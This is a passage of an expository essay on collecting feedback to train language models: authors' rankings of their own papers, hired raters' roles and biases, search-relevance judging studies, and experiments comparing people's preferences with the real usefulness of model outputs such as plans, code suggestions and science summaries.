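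For papers with several authors, ICML averages the adjusted scores that each author's ranking produces. This method reduced error most in the 2023 data, but Guo and colleagues show that it can reward lying. Because ICML makes only limited use of the scores, the stakes are lower, but honesty is still not guaranteed. In 2023, 59.4% of authors thought they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, point out that the proof covers a single conference, while real conferences recur every year, so authors can learn over time which rankings benefit them.

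They also object that authors with one paper get no benefit. Only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one paper, although 77% of papers had at least one such author. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *Rejoinder*, that authors may favour their students' papers or their own first-author work, and that only experiments with real consequences can show how much this matters. They were running a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 and expected to report on it later that year. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) extends the idea to prizes, where the incentive to misreport could be stronger.

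### Asking authors to compare

An author asked to score each of their papers can inflate every score. In *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, Su (2022) proves that, in his model, a question can guarantee honest answers whatever the exact form of an author's utility function only if it amounts to comparing the author's items in pairs. No informative question meets this condition for an author with a single item.

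In the NeurIPS survey, authors had nothing to gain from a high number but still gave numbers that were far too high, while their rankings of the same papers were useful. Like the previous result, this suggests that a developer who wants authors' judgments should show them several outputs and ask which is best, rather than ask for marks out of seven. Preference learning loses little without the marks, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Comparisons can also help when the judges are outsiders. In a simulation by Wang and Shi, where some reviewers were harsher than others, using each reviewer's ranking of the papers reduced the typical error from 0.85 to 0.75.

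Applying these conference findings to language models is an inference. In the studies, authors compared different papers they had written, whereas a model's user would compare several drafts of one text that the model produced. The authors had also spent months on the work they were judging, while someone choosing between two rewrites of an e-mail may spend a few seconds on the choice.

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) calls authors' rankings a limited signal because the rankings can't correct for differences in standards across a whole conference. Similarly, a writer's favourite of three drafts may still be bad. Writers are also sometimes satisfied with text that isn't in their own voice.

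Comparing two versions doesn't correct the e-mail senders' mistake either. An author choosing between two versions of a sarcastic message will hear the sarcasm in both and may pick the one in which readers are less likely to notice it. The author can say which version is closer to what they meant, but a developer has to show the message to somebody who doesn't already know it is sarcastic to find out whether the sarcasm comes across.

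## Rater preference: stand-in, evidence or authority

When a developer needs an outsider's judgment, it usually asks a hired rater. How much the rater's answer should count depends on why the developer is asking.

### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne describes three possible reasons for using raters' judgments. In *extension*, the developer has opinions about what a good output is but no time to judge every case, so raters answer as the developer would. In *evidence*, raters help the developer find out a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive. In *authority*, raters decide on behalf of the public, and the developer has reason to accept their decisions even if it thinks they are wrong.

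| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | When the developer may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which output best fits company policy | Whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the output is true, given what they know | When it has better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the output offensive | When it has better evidence of those views |
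| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Whether the system should be able to produce the output at all | Only if their decision is beyond reasonable limits |

A developer that wants raters to extend its own opinions can drop those who often disagree with it. It can't then claim that the remaining raters speak for the public, so Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible. Evidence and authority can be compatible, as they are in a jury. People accept jury verdicts both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

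Coyne's three roles involve the developer, the raters and the public, but not the author, so an author's objection would carry different weight under each. Suppose the woman who was about to shop for a wedding dress says that raters chose the wrong summary of her post. Under extension, her objection gives the developer no reason to change the label, unless it already wanted summaries that posters approve of. Under evidence, her objection is better evidence than any rater's choice of what she meant, but not of what a stranger would understand. Under authority, she has at most one vote, as a member of the public. It would be odd, though, to ask a sample of the public which summary best expresses one woman's fears. Coyne's main example of a question for the public is whether a model should take sides in a political controversy.

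He comes closest to giving authors a role when he discusses evidence of harm. He cites standpoint epistemology, which holds that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders would miss. A poster who knows that her future mother-in-law reads the forum would be one such person.

For questions of style, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. No tone is objectively correct, and he argues that the developer owns the model and no one else has standing. This is plausible for the tone of a chatbot's own replies, but much less so when the model is rewriting a student's essay, because the student has a claim to decide how her essay sounds.

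### Whose preferences the 2022 models learned

In their 2022 description of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to those of OpenAI. According to Coyne, their hiring of raters fitted this aim. They scored applicants' sample answers, compared applicants' rankings with their own, and generally turned down anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

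They also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. This question treats raters as a source of evidence, because it concerns knowledge the researchers might lack. The instructions were no clearer about the raters' role. Raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether "helpful" meant helpful in OpenAI's opinion, their own or most people's. If raters guessed differently, the reward model learned from answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

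Anthropic's researchers, training a similar assistant that year, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They didn't remove workers for disagreeing with them, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as using rater preference as evidence, but he notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which would have brought the workers' opinions closer to their own. His example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method that lets whoever runs a content filter choose which groups decide what is toxic, and in what proportions.

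Coyne thinks a mismatch between the raters' stated role and their real one can make a company appear less responsible for harm. The company could say that experts or the public had made a decision when it had picked and coached the people who made it. He proposes collecting separate judgments of accuracy, offensiveness and style, with different raters and questions for each, but somebody must still decide how much each quality counts.

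### How well outsiders judge a search

If raters serve as evidence, one can test them against the person whose need they are judging. Search engine researchers have been doing versions of this since about 1970. They compare engines using a test collection, which contains queries, a fixed set of documents, and labels recording which documents are relevant to each query. They then check which engine ranks the relevant documents highest.

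In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) sorted the people who supply these labels into three classes. Gold judges thought of the search topic themselves and are experts in the task. Silver judges are experts who didn't think of the topic, and bronze judges are non-experts who didn't think of it either. A gold label is a first-party label, and a typical hired rater is a bronze judge. The three classes agreed poorly with one another. Replacing gold labels with silver or bronze ones changed the engines' scores and ranking by small but consistent amounts, and the researchers concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for gold judges.

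Microsoft has tested outsiders on a far larger scale. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe labels that the company's Bing search engine collected from people who had actually run the search, at or near the time they ran it. Some were employees or contractors going about their normal work, and others were members of the public. The labels yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had preferred one to the other. Thomas and colleagues used these pairs to check four kinds of outsider:

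| Who labelled | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | – |
| Best crowd workers, closely supervised | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One-twentieth |

These figures depend on Bing's own contracts and training, and GPT-4 was using the best prompt from a series of experiments. On a public test collection, agreement with the original judges ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa across 42 paraphrases of the same instructions, and Thomas and colleagues could see no reason why one wording did better than another. To find out which prompt to trust, they needed labels from people who had the search need themselves.

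They also describe a mistake that hiring more raters would not correct. Someone who types the name of a bank may only want its website. If crowd workers don't realise this, they will all rate the bank's home page too low, and a search engine built on their labels will be bad at such searches.

Gold judges also make mistakes. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues invented 50 topics that reflected their own interests, such as whether lilies are poisonous to cats, and judged over 10,000 topic-page pairs. Two outside groups, five students at a Japanese university and five professional labellers from a Chinese company, judged the same pairs. Both groups saw a sentence describing what each topic's inventor wanted to know.

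The researchers then rechecked 218 pages that they had rejected but that both outsiders had found relevant and at least one had found highly relevant. They changed their judgment on 102 (46.8%). Many wrote in their notes that they didn't know how they had missed the page the first time.

This is less damaging to first-party labels than it seems. The 218 pages were the most suspicious rejections among thousands. The judges now had about nine pages per topic instead of about 200, and they knew that other people had disagreed with them, which may have made them more careful or more willing to give way. They still stood by 116 of their rejections. They did not re-examine pages that they had accepted and the outsiders had rejected, so the exercise could only reveal wrongful rejections. It does show that people can be careless when judging pages for their own information need, and that an attentive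 outsider may notice.

The outsiders' attentiveness made a large difference. Sakai and colleagues ranked 18 sets of search results using each group's labels and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Depending on the scoring method, the professionals' rankings had a tau of 0.52 to 0.80 with the gold rankings, so 76% to 90% of pairs were in the same order. The students' rankings had a tau of 0.25 to 0.49, or 62% to 75% of pairs. The professionals spent about 41 seconds on a page, the students 21, and the researchers 26.

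### Low agreement, stable rankings

Judges can disagree about the relevance of most documents and still produce similar rankings of search engines. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, relabelled part of a collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Eight academics graded passages for 43 queries on a four-point scale, with two people grading each query. The overlap between their grades and the original ones was 0.15, where 1 would be complete agreement. Yet the search systems ranked almost identically under the old and new labels, with a tau of about 0.9, which means that about 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order.

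One reason is that a strict judge is strict with every system. The new labels generally lowered the scores, which doesn't change the systems' order if all the scores fall by about the same amount. The other reason is that each system's score is an average over queries. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.05 points, and the choice of judge shifts the difference on any single query by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. On one query, A would score higher only about 60% of the time. Averaged over 43 queries, the standard deviation falls to 0.2/√43 ≈ 0.03, and A would score higher about 95% of the time.

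This works only if the judges' errors on different queries are unrelated. If most judges share a habit that favours one kind of system, as with the crowd workers and the bank's website, adding queries makes the wrong ranking more certain. The small but consistent differences that Bailey and colleagues found look like the effect of shared habits.

The result also doesn't show that outsiders can replace the person who searched. The queries came from Bing's logs with no description of what the searchers wanted, so Parry and colleagues were comparing one set of outsiders with another. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about speech problems, one judge imagined someone worried about a brother or sister, and the other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between them. Their agreement was close to chance. Misreadings of this kind cancel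 out over 43 queries, but that doesn't help the person who typed this one and got one page of results.

Training on labels is riskier than using them to rank systems, because a system that learns from labels can pick up the labellers' particular interpretations. A developer who uses labels only to choose between two finished systems needs the average to be right. Parry and colleagues found that systems based on large language models, or trained on the output of such models, changed rank the most under the new labels. They suspect that years of development against the same collection have fitted some systems to its original judges' opinions.

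### Confidence and agreement

Qualities that the developer never asked about can also sway raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Across all the answers, ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since better answers may simply sound more confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence, though the researchers relied on their own judgment to identify them.

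In another test, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question. Raters gave these lower marks more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as less factually accurate, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. This suggests that raters who dislike an answer may find fault with it in every respect.

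A preference for confident writing would hurt authors who are tentative on purpose. If the student who wrote that a war was "inevitable" decides "likely" is the better claim, raters with this bias could still prefer her original sentence.

Raters might also reward a model for agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three large collections of human choices. They had a language model score how far each answer went along with the user's claims, and also judge whether the claims were right. Their measure is how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

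| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference is reasonable, since a model ought to agree with someone who is right. The exception is the 23.4-point preference among the website's users, who strongly favoured answers that supported them on moral and personal questions where they were wrong. These users were judging answers to their own messages, while the people in the other two collections were closer to outsiders and showed little or no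 such preference. This fits Lambert's worry that people who write a prompt will reward flattery, but the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could have contributed.

### The same person, asked twice

A rater's choice is also poor evidence if the same rater would choose differently tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. They looked for signs of this in two public collections of ratings. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This rater may have found the answer balanced at first and evasive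 later.

Ghafouri and colleagues picked those examples from a set of 44 repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. The second collection, in which people rated how harmful requests were, is a better guide. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

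These errors may not cancel out. People who rated similar requests inconsistently also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points out of 100, and excluding these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. Part of the pattern could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Age, politics and other personal traits did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent.

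People who judge answers to their own questions are not very consistent either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again:

| First answer | Chose the same side again | Rate |
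|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. But people are bound to be somewhat inconsistent, and this limits how well anyone could predict their choices. Suppose a person has a usual preference for every pair and expresses it with probability p. Two answers about the same pair then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so a rater who knew the person's usual preferences perfectly would still match a single choice only 80% of the time.

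In practice, outsiders do much worse. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 each question, the relevant facts about the person and both answers. On pairs where the person had a strong preference, it picked the answer they preferred 58.1% of the time. Always picking the answer without personal information would have scored 55%, and a model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. At Bing, GPT-4 did better than that comparison might suggest, probably because it is easier to tell which web page suits a query than how much personal information a stranger wants a chatbot to mention.

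### Judging on someone else's behalf

Developers sometimes ask raters to put themselves in a particular user's position. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) gave six graduate students pairs of answers to programming questions and a description of the user, either a beginner or an advanced developer. The students chose the answer they thought would suit that user better. On questions taken unchanged from a standard test, they agreed with one another 94% of the time.

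The students agreed less when the questions had been rewritten to include the user's circumstances and wishes. There were only eight such questions, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The rewritten questions and their answers were longer, which may explain some of the drop. But the students also said it was hard to judge requests based on technical preferences they didn't share or fully understand, and several admitted to skimming the longest answers and relying on rules of thumb.

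The 94% is probably inflated, since the researchers left out pairs with very long answers and pairs on which their model judges disagreed too much. The users were also invented, so nobody could check whether they would have preferred the answer the students agreed on.

Even so, a developer can't avoid the problem by using only generic questions. In the main experiment, when language models judged on behalf of the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller OpenAI model in 3% of comparisons with generic questions and 77% with personalised ones. Raters who agree perfectly on the generic questions could therefore prefer the wrong model for that user.

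### The case for raters

Despite these problems, raters are worth using because they are more impartial than authors and requesters. Authors at NeurIPS overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, and Chatbot Arena users liked being told they were right. Raters may fall for a confident tone, but they aren't defending their own work or trying to win a personal argument.

Raters are also available in large numbers whenever the developer needs them. In the Reddit experiment, they compared summaries produced long after the posters had left the discussions.

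Raters can improve with training and information. Bing's best crowd workers were much more accurate than its typical ones, and Sakai and colleagues' professionals matched the gold rankings far better than the students did. In a 2008 study that Sakai and colleagues cite, non-experts labelled search results more accurately after reading a statement of what the searcher was looking for, and an author could write a similar statement in a minute.

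Human raters are also affordable, though this argument for using them is weaker than it used to be. If a language model gives better labels than Bing's employees at a fraction of the cost, then cost is a reason to use the model instead. People can still check the model's labels, and they are members of the public, which matters if rater preference is treated as an authority.

The most general argument for raters is that their mistakes average out. Let t be whatever the developer wants to measure, such as how well a summary conveys what the poster meant. Then

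label from rater i = t + b + eᵢ

expected squared error of the average of n labels = b² + s²/n

Here b is an error that all the raters share, and eᵢ is rater i's own error, which is independent of everyone else's, averages zero and has variance s². Hiring more raters shrinks the second term towards nothing and leaves the first as it was. With an invented s of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the squared error is:

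| Number of raters | Small shared error (b = 0.5) | Large shared error (b = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

Suppose the poster gives one hasty label with no systematic error but a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1.00. Four raters estimate what she would say on reflection better than this label does if their shared error is small, but a hundred do worse if it is large. Averaging two of her hasty labels, given far enough apart for their errors to be independent, would halve her expected squared error.

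The same holds when raters vote between two outputs. If each of nine raters has a 60% chance of picking the right one and they err independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. But if most people misread the post and each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 27% of the time, less often than a single rater.

Whether b is large depends on what t is. OpenAI selected and coached its workers to agree with its researchers. If t is the researchers' judgment, this reduces b. If t is what the poster meant, it reduces the differences between raters but may leave them all with the researchers' misreadings, and their high agreement will look like accuracy.

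Raters' agreement with one another can't reveal b, because they all share it. A developer therefore needs some first-party labels, though not necessarily many. Thomas and colleagues recommend collecting a small, careful set from real searchers and using it to choose who or what does the rest of the labelling. A developer of summarising models could likewise ask a few hundred posters to judge summaries of their own recent posts, find out where raters go wrong, and choose or train raters accordingly.

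## Reader utility: what an output lets its reader do

Reader utility is measured by outcomes, such as whether readers find the answers they need, avoid mistakes, save time or understand something they didn't before. To find out which of two medicine leaflets helps patients more, a developer has to give them to people and see what those people can then do. A rater can say which leaflet looks clearer without taking the medicine. Readers' stated preferences are also a separate measurement, and may or may not match the outcomes.

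In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) defined a useful summary as one that helps someone complete a task, and measured how long people took and how correct their results were. They gave graduate students either a news article or a summary of it and set three tasks: answering questions, choosing topic labels, and judging how similar two articles were. Summaries helped more with labels and similarity, which depend on an overall impression, than with questions, which often depend on a detail.

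Usefulness also depends on why someone wants a summary. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) lists five purposes: finding a document, previewing it, replacing it, refreshing one's memory of it, and being prompted to read it. On Reddit, a TL;DR is more often a preview than a replacement, so "Emma music gud yes very love magic" may be quite a good TL;DR if it gives readers an idea of the post.

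Any measure of utility needs something to compare the text with:

utility of a text = expected result with the text − expected result with the alternative

The alternative to reading a given summary might be reading the full article, another summary or nothing. Nobody can fairly test the same person on the same task under both conditions, because a reader who has done the task once already knows the answer. Experimenters therefore assign texts to readers at random and compare the groups' results.

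### Plans people liked and plans that worked

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell in advance which text will help them. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, write 600 plans, two for each of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. A plan gives the steps for answering a question but not the answers. For example, a plan for working out where the first tsar was born would start with finding out who the first tsar was.

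The 126 users saw each question with both plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, or declared a tie. The program then gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had chosen, and revealed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. As an incentive, the twelve fastest and most accurate users won $50 each. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

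A plan can look good simply because able people happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. Leaving out some scaling constants, the model is

P(user j answers item i correctly) = σ(γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))

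average log(time) = μ + γᵢ(βᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty, γ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones, μ is a baseline, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The second equation uses only correct answers, since a quick wrong answer is no sign of help. A single β has to fit both the accuracy and the times, which is how the two measures become one. Both plans for a question share its difficulty, so the plan with the lower β is the more helpful.

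Suppose γ is 1. A user of average skill (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of success with a plan whose β is 0, while a strong user (θ = 1.5) has a 73% chance with a worse plan (β = 0.5). Comparing raw success rates would favour the worse plan. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions with simple averages, so correcting for user skill mattered little in practice.

They then checked how often various signals picked the more helpful of the two plans, counting a tie as half right:

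| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o expected to help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The agent in the last row carried out the plans itself, with similar tools. Guessing would score 50%. The reward models did better at predicting which plan users preferred, scoring 53% to 67%. This is unsurprising because developers mostly train them on preferences.

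Some of the poor performance may be noise. If the questions split evenly between maths and trivia, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so most of the signals are hard to distinguish from guessing or from one another. Only about seven people tried each plan, too, so the experiment must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as the more helpful. Suppose it was right about 75% of the pairs. A judge who picks the truly better plan with probability p would then score

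0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

and even a perfect judge would score only 75%. Solving for p turns the users' 52% in maths into 54% and their 55.7% in trivia into 61%. On that assumption, noise hides some skill in trivia but very little in maths.

Because the program ignored users' choices, Balepur and colleagues could also check whether individuals know what suits them, even if the majority is wrong. Users were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so a model tailored to each person's preferences would probably have helped them no more than a general one.

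Users responded to how a plan looked, preferring fewer and shorter steps. They also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with repetitive wording ("find x", then "find y"), which may have seemed orderly. Five such features accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in the models' preferences. The same features accounted for about 5% of the variation in helpfulness in trivia and none in maths. Shorter trivia plans did help people more, though.

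In one maths question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each, and users have to find her average number of three-pointers per game. Most users preferred a plan that starts from the season's total. The other plan works out a single game: she averages 345 / 15 = 23 points, and subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9, or three three-pointers. Everyone who used the single-game plan was right first time, compared with 30% of those who used the season-total plan. In trivia, one step of a popular plan was to look for a director's "biggest box office hit", and the search engine led five users to an irrelevant page, which they could hardly have foreseen from reading the plan.

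A plan could be free of mistakes and still not help the person using it. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, by users and by the agent, with some of the least helpful plans. Most often, a step in the plan was correct but the user or agent carried it out badly.

The experiment used models from 2024 and covers plans for short questions with checkable answers, which a chatbot would normally answer without writing a plan. Outcomes are much harder to define for an essay or a condolence letter, and collecting them was expensive even for these short questions, as the study cost $4,000. The users also chose between the plans before trying either one, and their opinions might have been better informed afterwards.

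### Opinions formed through use

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and others could ask a model questions in a chat window. People working alone took about 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in seconds per task | Typing suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
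|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, smaller | +10 | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, larger | −64 | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15% | 5.1 |

The larger CodeLlama model apparently saved programmers about a minute per task, although the estimate is uncertain (p = .12), while the smaller one saved no time. Yet programmers accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and gave it the lowest rating. They complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and its chat version took ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. When they accepted its code, they were more likely to keep it than code from the smaller model. The mismatch between preference and usefulness was limited to the larger CodeLlama, since GPT-3.5 was both the most popular of the three models and the most useful.

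Expectations can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each read a web page that described one of six models accurately, oversold it or undersold it, then used that model for three tasks. Whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt while using it predicted how their impression of it changed, but how well they did on the tasks didn't. On this evidence, a developer might raise its ratings by advertising more modestly, with no change in what its users achieve.

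### What readers understood

Asking readers questions is the obvious way to test a text meant to inform. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, gave 150 online workers plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical papers, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The workers rated the two kinds about equally but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written ones, even though standard readability formulas had scored GPT-4's summaries as easier. Workers who rated a summary highly did tend to get slightly more answers right, so their ratings were somewhat informative.

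Readers understood machine-written summaries better than expert-written ones in a study with a newer model and a different set-up. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They then questioned a GPT-5.2 chatbot about three other reviews and received a summary of each, tailored to their questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones, which they also rated higher on all nine scales.

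The tailored summaries did better on both measures, but each person's ratings were almost unrelated to how much that person understood (correlations of 0.08 or less). With only 50 people, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Everyone also read the experts' summaries first, and the conversation with the chatbot may have taught people as much as the summary that followed. In separate tests, when Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a reader's profile, the share of its added explanations that medical literature supported fell from 64% to 51%, as judged by GPT-5.2 itself.

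In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people found GPT-4's summaries of court opinions clearer than those on the legal website Justia, and they were also more likely to identify the court's decision with GPT-4's summaries. Preference is therefore sometimes a good guide to utility, but a developer facing a new task can't know how good without measuring outcomes at least once.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

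Scientists often limit their conclusions to the people, doses and periods they studied. Readers in a hurry may find these limits tiresome, and many models leave them out. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by turning a finding about particular people into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

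The 100 articles also had summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for other experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries and no version of Llama, so the article overgeneralized the finding, much as the models had overgeneralized the findings they summarized.

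The models differed enormously. For 100 medical abstracts, the number of texts with a broad conclusion was:

| | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on raters' choices encourages broad claims, because raters may prefer confident answers, but they didn't test this. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and their rates of overgeneralization varied so much that they are a poor guide to the rates of current models.

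Peters and Chin-Yee judged the broader claims against the original text and did not check whether those claims were true, so in effect they measured departures from author intent. They accept that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now, and that a general statement can make a complex finding easier to follow. Grawitch replies in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether broadening is a mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

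One of the abstracts reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A parent could learn from either version whether the drug controls blood sugar, probably more quickly from Llama's. But a parent who wondered whether the drug would also help a child lose weight, or whether it would keep working for years, would need the details missing from Llama's version.

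The result of an outcome test depends on which questions the researchers ask. Guo and colleagues asked about a paper's motivation, methods and main results, while Chan and colleagues left out methodological details because they considered them less important for lay readers. A summary that omitted the paper's hedges could still do very well on either test.

The readers who most need a simple summary seem the least likely to supply the caution it leaves out. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees rated conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a bare general claim ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople thought the bare claims applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated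 them higher still. The participants only rated sentences, so the study can't show whether anyone would have made a worse decision.

Whether a reader is better off without the hedge depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a treatment suits 80 out of 100 readers. The broad summary is easy, so 90 readers understand it, and all 90 take the treatment. Only 70 understand the hedged summary, but they can work out whether the treatment suits them. Anyone who doesn't understand the summary they read doesn't take the treatment.

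| | Broad summary | Hedged summary |
|---|---|---|
| Take a treatment that suits them | 72 | 56 |
| Take a treatment that doesn't suit them | 18 | 0 |
| Miss a treatment that would have suited them | 8 | 24 |
| Rightly leave it alone | 2 | 20 |

The broad summary keeps 16 people from missing a suitable treatment but leads 18 to take an unsuitable one. With these invented numbers, it is better overall only if taking an unsuitable treatment does less than 16/18 (about 89%) as much harm as missing a suitable one. That might be true of a mild skin cream but not of a drug with serious side effects.

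A summary can often be easy to read and still keep a finding's main limits, as in "In a six-month trial, the drug improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes but did not change their body mass index." The experts at NEJM Journal Watch did not broaden conclusions significantly more often than the articles they summarized, though their task was easier because their readers expect hedges.

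### Which reader, and whose interests

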